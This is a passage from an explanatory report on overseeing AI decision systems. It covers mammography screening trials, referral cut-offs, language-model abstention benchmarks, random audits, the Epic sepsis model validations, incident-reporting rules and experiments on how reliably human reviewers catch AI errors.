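Those figures depend on the adjustment. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This left more of the difficult examinations in the group without AI. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 and 38.4. The conclusion that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues tested the model by using it to estimate the effect of a fictitious intervention, and the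 estimate was almost zero, as it should have been. This result supports the model, but MASAI's random assignment still provides better evidence.

PRAIM did not measure how much work AI could save, because both radiologists still read every examination. Within the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds for one without a tag and 99 seconds for one in the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer readings, and detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI instead of 17.6%. That loss seems very small, although the calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found.

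### Cancers with low scores

The proportion of cancers found at screening that had low scores was very similar across the studies. The third row below comes from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, which applied an AI system to past examinations in Norway.

| Study | Share of examinations in the low-score group | Share of cancers found at screening in that group |
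|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first analysis (scores 1–7) | 76% | 2.5% |
| PRAIM (tagged "normal") | 57% | 1.6% |
| Norway (lowest 70% of scores) | 70% | 1.8% |

This table excludes cancers that both the radiologist and the AI system missed. Interval cancers give some idea of how many there were. In the Norwegian data, 93% of cancers found at screening were in the top tenth of scores, but only 38% of interval cancers were. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an old and a new version of one system. The share of screen-detected cancers with the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The new version looked clearly better when judged on cancers that radiologists had already found, but it was no better at finding those they had missed.

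Lång and colleagues also cite a figure of 45% for the version in MASAI. If that held in the trial, the other 55%, about 45 of the 82 women with interval cancers, had scores of 1 to 9 and so had only one reader. This is a rough estimate, because the 45% comes from past examinations in other programmes and the trial's headline results do not break down the 82 by score. A second reader would not have caught most of these cancers, because in reviews cited by Lång and colleagues, only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

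Women who have had breast surgery or have markers left from a biopsy may be at greater risk of a falsely low score, because both can change the image. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, of 18 interval cancers in this group, the tool had given eight a low score and only one an elevated score.

PRAIM also hints that a "normal" tag can affect the reader. Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with the AI viewer (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women without it (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists may have looked less carefully when they could see the tag. But the numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so the difference could also be due to chance or to who read which examinations.

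### When the images change

MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI system, and a single hospital unit read the mammograms. PRAIM covered five makes of machine and three updates to the AI models. Neither study was designed to measure how changes in the incoming images affect a referral rule.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in London. The researchers ran Google's screening system at 12 sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care, and set its cut-off using data from 2016. At the two screening services involved, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers reset the cut-off, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

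The system was still as good as before at ranking examinations with cancer above those without. Only the cut-off was wrong, but a referral rule is mostly a cut-off. The mistake was easy to notice because it caused so many recalls. If the scores had drifted downwards instead, it would have been harder to notice, because the system would have flagged fewer women and the clinics would have been less busy. Kelly and colleagues add that the rates varied a lot from week to week, which makes a gradual drift hard to spot.

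In MASAI, the system may have referred slightly too few examinations to a second reader. Its makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, so about 5,300 women would have received a score of 10 and had a second reader. Only 3,800 examinations, or 7.2%, received that score. The trial's results were still good, but the alerts NIST suggests should detect this kind of change.

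### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can refer a question by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for a missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no proper answer as posed, such as those that omit something essential or contain a false assumption. Even the leading models of mid-2025 had trouble with most of the datasets. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on questions that nobody can answer yet to almost no correct abstentions on MediQ, a set of medical cases. *RefusalBench* (2025) describes MediQ as a test of whether models ask questions to resolve uncertainty before answering, so models did worst where asking would have been especially valuable.

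Larger models were no better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length made their answers more accurate but the models less likely to abstain when they should. The models may still have the information they need to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even though the models often answer both. A referral system that relies on what the model writes would miss those signs.

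*Abstain-R1* (2026) again finds that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better with unanswerable questions. It also finds that a three-billion-parameter model trained to decline such questions and then explain what was missing matched or beat much larger models without this training. The explanation helps whoever receives the question. A nurse who is told "the patient's weight is missing", rather than just "I don't know", knows what to do next.

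*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, and finds that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare but real ones. This gives operators an easy test. A hospital could ask its chatbot about 100 invented drugs, where any confident description is wrong, before trusting what it writes about rarely prescribed drugs.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a method that lets the operator choose how cautious the model should be. A sentence in each prompt indicates the reward for abstaining, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in the tests. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, a model with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule again, and it resembles the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The method depends on the model's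 estimate of how likely it is to be right, which is too high for many models.

A more cautious model leaves more questions unanswered. The researchers tested their model on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 were unanswerable. A model that declined every prompt would handle all 3,678 correctly but leave 4,542 answerable questions unanswered. The benchmark also counts declining an answerable question as a mistake when the question is too hard for the model. In an office where a person can take over, declining such a question is the right choice.

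Suppose a benefits office's chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it declines the 150 questions with the lowest scores, it might avoid 60 errors and withhold 90 right answers. Declining another 150 might avoid only ten more errors and withhold 140 right answers. At the costs used earlier, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, this second step costs 750 and saves 1,000, so it is still just worth taking. But this assumes that a person promptly answers every question the chatbot declines. If the chatbot tells a claimant to phone an office with a two-hour queue, she may give up without applying.

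## How errors the system did not flag are found

Referral shows human reviewers only the errors in cases that the system flagged as uncertain. To find other errors, an organisation needs evidence that does not depend on the system's confidence score. It can recheck unflagged cases, compare outputs with a separate source, ask outsiders to test the system, or collect reports from the people the system affects.

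### Random audits

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI reported normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. UK law currently prohibits this by requiring a human to sign each report. In some studies, tools set up for this job caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Hospitals now check quality partly by looking for discrepancies between reports, which is impossible if no radiologist has read the image. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal.

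The number they need to read follows from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the "normal" X-rays are really abnormal, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If radiologists find no errors in 300 X-rays, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need to check 3,000 X-rays and find no errors. Even then, an AI that clears 20,000 X-rays a year could be missing about 20 abnormalities. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

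The rule assumes that the radiologists recognise every error they see. If they would notice only 70%, they need about 4,300 clean cases to support the same limit of 0.1%. They may also look less carefully at images they know the AI has cleared, as the German screening study hinted, so it is better to mix the sample into their ordinary work without a label. Nash and colleagues separately suggest giving radiologists some random normal X-rays, because people who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like. The same X-rays could serve both purposes.

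A simple random sample consists mainly of common cases, which may not be the most serious. Suppose the 90,000 unreferred decisions in the earlier example were about benefits, and 9,000 of them stopped someone's payments completely. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 300 of those, so even if the office found no errors, the error rate among stopped payments could still be as high as 1%. If the office instead checked 1,500 stopped payments and 1,500 other decisions and found no errors, that limit would fall to 0.2%.

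The office then has to correct for the imbalance when it estimates the total number of errors. If it finds 30 errors among the stopped payments, each represents six decisions (9,000 ÷ 1,500), which makes 180 errors. If it finds 12 among the other decisions, each represents 54, which makes 648, for an estimated total of 828. Without this correction, applying the sample's overall error rate of 1.4% to all 90,000 decisions would give 1,260.

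Audits are much harder when nobody knows the right answer. A second radiologist can recognise a missed bleed only if it is visible on the scan. Some outcomes appear late, such as the cancers that doctors diagnosed up to two years after screening. Others never appear because the decision prevents them. A bank that refuses a loan will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its system rejects and see whether they repay, but a hospital could not safely send home a random share of patients who seem to be bleeding.

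### Independent checks

An audit covers a sample of cases, often weeks later. Other checks can run on every case while the system works. Suppose a benefits system reads a claimant's monthly income from a scanned payslip. A rule on plausible values would stop the claim if the system read €2,400 as €24,000. The rule costs almost nothing to run, but it would not stop the claim if the system read €2,400 as €2,100, which is also an ordinary income. A comparison with tax records could catch both errors, because the tax office got its figure from the employer and not from the scan.

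A second sensor can reveal an error that the first did not flag. If two thermometers in a chemical plant disagree, the operators know that at least one is wrong, even if both readings are plausible. With three thermometers, the control system can use the readings of the two that agree. However, all three may be wrong together if they sit in the same pocket of cool air.

The independence of checks matters more than their number. Suppose each check misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, two checks together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of all errors come from a cause that defeats every check, such as a payslip that was already wrong when the office scanned it. Two checks then miss 5.3%, and three or even a hundred miss about 5%. An office with one program that reads the payslip would gain more from adding a comparison with tax records than from adding 99 more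 such programs. Adding a different AI model also helps less than it seems to, because language models often choose the same wrong answer. NIST applies the idea to people as well, recommending that assessments involve experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers.

Organisations can also monitor inputs and outputs for *drift*, a gradual change in the cases or in how the system handles them. NIST suggests setting control limits, which separate ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. Suppose the head-scan tool examines 2,000 scans a month and normally flags 8% of them, or 160. Chance alone makes that number vary, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the limits are three standard deviations either side of 160, the hospital investigates any month with fewer than 124 or more than 196 flagged scans.

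If a new scanner made the tool miss 16 more bleeds a month, the monthly count would fall to about 144, well inside the limits. A running total would pass its own three-standard-deviation limit after about six months, by which time the tool would have missed nearly 100 more bleeds. Narrower limits would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. A smaller hospital would wait longer, because its counts vary more in proportion to their size.

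Drift monitoring works without anyone knowing the right answers, which is both its great advantage and its main weakness. A fall in flagged scans could mean that the tool is missing bleeds or that fewer patients have them, and someone has to read some scans to find out which. As with the recruitment filter, an error that has been present since the first day causes no change for the monitoring to detect.

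### The Epic sepsis model

Outside researchers can find errors the system did not flag because they compare its output with actual outcomes instead of its past behaviour. The best-known example in medicine is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

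*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model caught just 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late.

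The study also measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the model achieved 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital that read only the fact sheet could not have known how much the definition affected the results.

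A later study cast doubt on whether the model was independent of the doctors it was supposed to warn. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. A doctor who orders a blood culture or antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, and the model could pick up that suspicion from the patient's record. It would then be least useful for the patients who most needed it, those whose sepsis the doctors had overlooked.

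Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For version 2, the researchers set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

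| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before the model had a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The first version had an AUROC of between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, and the second did better at all of them. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second version's AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. When it was right, it typically gave a warning between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before those orders.

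The results still varied a lot between hospitals. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer there. The study also excluded cases that began in the first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to give a reliable score in that hour. These made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, as the last row of the table shows. If the study had included them, a cut-off that catches 60% of the other cases would have caught only about 42% of the total.

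The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a useful alert. Over a whole hospital stay, staff would have to respond to four to eight alerts for each true one. If an alert counts only when sepsis follows within four hours, they would have to respond to 24 to 69.

Even this study could not find every error, because it counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A septic patient whom both the model and the staff missed would appear in the data as a patient without sepsis. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which can help make a false alarm look like a correct prediction. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes this second problem less worrying but does not help identify the patients whom everyone missed.

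A good result in an outside test at one hospital may not hold at another. The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each health system test the new version on its own patients.

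### What hospitals monitor

Most US hospitals say that they do some testing of this kind. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their patient records. Of those, 79% said that they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know, and only about 3% said that they did no monitoring, so the bigger problem may be hospitals that do not know whether anyone is doing it.

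*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models. ONC's more detailed figures suggest that this figure excludes hospitals that monitored only some of their models. More seriously, the review adds that most of the hospitals lacked continuous drift detection. A hospital could have answered "yes" to the survey after checking one model once.

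*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, audits of past cases or reports of harm. Hospitals with less money may monitor their models less. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. A small hospital that buys a model is therefore less likely to test it, even though it may know less about how the model works.

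More hospitals now need to find errors that their generative AI systems did not flag. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Staff can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but a note that leaves out a symptom may never lead to an outcome that anyone can trace back to it. To find such omissions, someone has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings, which the hospital must keep long enough for the check.

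### Reports from users and the public

People who use a system or are affected by its decisions sometimes notice errors that no monitoring was designed to find. A nurse may see that the sepsis model never raises an alert for patients on one ward. A claimant's appeal may reveal a mistake that affects thousands of others. But such reports are a poor way to estimate how common errors are, because people miss some errors and often do not report the ones they notice. Nash and colleagues think relying on incident reports would probably be insufficient for AI that clears X-rays by itself, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

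Reports are more useful when somebody combines them. Suppose a faulty update makes the head-scan tool miss one extra bleed a month at each of 200 hospitals. Staff at each hospital would see 12 extra misses a year and could easily put them down to chance. If they reported only 5% of these misses, the manufacturer would still receive 120 reports a year about the same fault. Incident-reporting laws are meant to get such reports to someone who can see the pattern.

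Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes dividing this work into three parts. Technical monitoring would cover drift and error rates, clinical monitoring would cover late diagnoses and how often doctors override the system, and organisational monitoring would cover training and use outside the instructions. It also recommends that contracts specify which duties fall to the provider and which to the hospital, since otherwise the provider may lack outcome data and the hospital may lack technical data.

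Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a "serious incident" to the authorities. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. In the United States, medical device rules give manufacturers and hospitals separate duties to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to each other.

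| Who reports | What they report | Latest deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| EU provider | Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU provider | A death | 10 days |
| EU provider | A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| US manufacturer, to the FDA | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent a substantial public health risk |
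| US hospital, to the FDA and manufacturer | A death | 10 working days |
| US hospital, normally to the manufacturer | A serious injury | 10 working days |

The EU duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they should begin to have a practical effect when the postponed high-risk rules start to apply, in December 2027 and August 2028. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already has a system for reporting injuries and deaths.

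All these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they don't start while an error is undetected. The supermarket chain's mistaken rejections of applicants with foreign certificates could well be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident, but the provider has nothing to report until someone links the rejections to the filter. Similarly, when the head-scan tool in the US misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, the hospital may record the event as the radiologist's mistake and never mention the software.

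The US rules have two further gaps. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that have caused no death or serious injury, although near misses are often the earliest evidence of a fault. They also have to report problems only with software that counts as a medical device, and US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from that category. A hospital can report voluntarily in both situations, but doing so takes staff time and brings it little direct benefit.

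### Acting on a finding

An organisation that finds an error should first ask who else it affected. In an earlier example, a benefits system wrongly decided 800 of 10,000 claims with foreign documents. If an audit finds a few of these mistakes and a reviewer notices that they involve foreign documents, the office can reopen all 10,000 claims, which takes about 830 hours at five minutes each. Correcting only the claims in the audit would leave nearly all the affected people with the wrong decision. The remaining mistakes would also stay in the office's records, and a new model trained on those records could learn to repeat them.

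The right change to the system depends on the cause of the errors. If wrong outputs tend to have slightly lower scores than right ones, the office can refer more low-scoring outputs to a person. Claims with foreign documents have confident scores, so they should all go to a person regardless of score. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the options for a system whose performance has declined as review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk. Withdrawal makes sense when the errors have no clear pattern or when nobody can check the cases that remain. However, the people who take over may make more errors than the system did, so an organisation should measure their error rate before it assumes that switching the system off is safe.

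It is easier to decide what should trigger a review, and who should respond, before anything has gone wrong. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends choosing two or three conditions in advance that automatically trigger a review, such as worsening results for one group of patients, and making a standing group responsible for responding. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford Health Care that also links monitoring to specific actions. Without such a plan, a department that has come to rely on a tool can keep putting off a decision by asking for more data.

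Publishing a finding does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the second version of its sepsis model for real-time prediction, while more than 100 were still using the first.

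## How well human reviewers catch errors

Audits and outside tests usually find errors after they have affected someone. To catch errors sooner, many organisations have a person review each output before it takes effect. The reviewer can remove errors but can also introduce new ones.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones and overrides 2% of the 980 right ones. She removes 10 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises to about 30, though she may well think she is careful because she leaves 98% of the right outputs alone.

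Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > wrong-override rate × share of outputs that are right

For a reviewer who catches half of all errors, the limits are as follows.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong-override rate at which review stops helping |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% |

As a system improves, its reviewers must make fewer wrong overrides for their review to remain useful. The reviewer in the example would improve the results if 5% of the outputs were wrong, but she makes them worse at 2%. An office that buys a better system and keeps the same reviewers could therefore turn a useful review into a harmful one.

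This count treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the head-scan tool misses a bleed, the patient may die, while a radiologist who wrongly overrides a "no bleed" result may only cause an unnecessary second scan. If a wrong override counts as one unit of harm and a missed bleed as ten, the reviewer prevents 100 units and causes about 20, so her work is worthwhile. In a benefits office, a wrong override could stop somebody's payments, which may be just as bad as the error the reviewer is there to catch.

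### Evidence from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

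The researchers compared results using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks.

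| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When people checked an AI's judgements of hotel reviews, they overrode correct answers four more times per 100 reviews than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If they are right, human review works best on tasks that people do better than the AI, and organisations need the AI least for those tasks.

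Results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. The experiments mostly scored accuracy, without accounting for which errors did more harm. A hospital, for example, could reasonably accept a few more false alarms to miss fewer bleeds. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to any particular workplace, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves the results.

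### A system that stopped working

A reviewer should be most valuable when a system that used to work well starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of such a failure with 48 participants. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

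Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations that seemed to come from an AI system but were chosen by the researchers. The recommendations were right for nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which was a more obvious sign that something was wrong.

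Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They would have scored 90% in the first block by accepting every recommendation, so they must have overridden some of the correct ones. The share they overrode was between about one in ten (if they never corrected the one wrong recommendation) and about one in five (if they always corrected it).

In the other three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they would have been without it. The researchers could tell because half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and their initial accuracy stayed about the same throughout. After seeing the recommendation, they changed some of their correct answers to wrong ones.

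Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy equaled the catch rate. Participants caught 58% of the errors, not much more than the 50% they would have caught on average by ignoring the AI and tossing a coin.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants also lost confidence in their own classifications, and those who judged first became less confident even before they saw the AI's answer. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, and they tentatively suggest that this led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

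The trial was small and artificial. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. Most real systems do not go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and participants had no patient to examine. But some of the artificial features should have made the errors easier to catch. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they met far more errors than a doctor would in normal work.

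### Relying on the machine

The heart-sound trial mixed several possible causes of failure, but an earlier mammography experiment more clearly isolated the effect of seeing a wrong recommendation. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and others (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

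| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists caught the AI's wrong suggestions at the highest rate but still missed more than half of them. However, the AI was simulated, and Sánchez warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

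These results are compatible with the Swedish and German screening studies, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. Those studies measured the overall result with a system whose scores were usually informative, and such a system can improve radiologists' overall performance even if they rarely notice its mistakes. The mistakes are still a problem for the women affected, and they would matter much more if the system got worse.

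People also overlook errors they could easily check. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the others, which made it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

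A teacher who left the mark of 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

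The AI label made things somewhat worse for students who deserved a higher mark, but teachers also left about half of a colleague's error uncorrected. Much of the problem seems to be that people stay close to any number they are given. If an organisation replaces AI decisions with human ones but keeps the same review, the review will probably not work well either.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted the AI's harsh marks largely because they saw it as competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the researchers asked about competence only after teachers had given their marks, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These differences between groups are uncertain,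 but they do not suggest that people who are enthusiastic about technology are the best at overseeing it.

Reviewers can pass on a system's bias even if they don't follow the system's advice very closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

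One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they tended to favour men instead of women. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not the nationality bias.

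Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the problem as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Even this weak reliance on the AI changed who got the job or loan. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

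In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that were biased toward applicants of certain races. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices reflected the models' biases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes increased racial disparities in those decisions.

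### Rare errors

Wrong outputs were common in all of these experiments, but in the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, only about one in 112 unreferred cases was wrong. People tend to miss things they seldom see, even when no AI is involved.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how often radiologists missed cancers in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. The session also differed from clinical work in that the radiologists knew it was a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

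A reviewer looking for rare AI errors faces much the same task as someone looking for rare cancers on X-rays. A reviewer who finds nothing in 100 cases can reasonably expect nothing in the next one and look at it more briefly. Catch rates from experiments with many errors are therefore likely to be too high for a system that is rarely wrong. The 50% catch rate in the first example also looks optimistic when only one output in 50 contains an error.

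### Loss of skill

Even an attentive reviewer needs to be able to do the task herself, and she may get less practice once the AI does it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and others, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight such growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the main type of growth they look for, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

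A fall of six percentage points is large, especially as the doctors were experienced. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies at the centres, with and without AI, nearly doubled in the later period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

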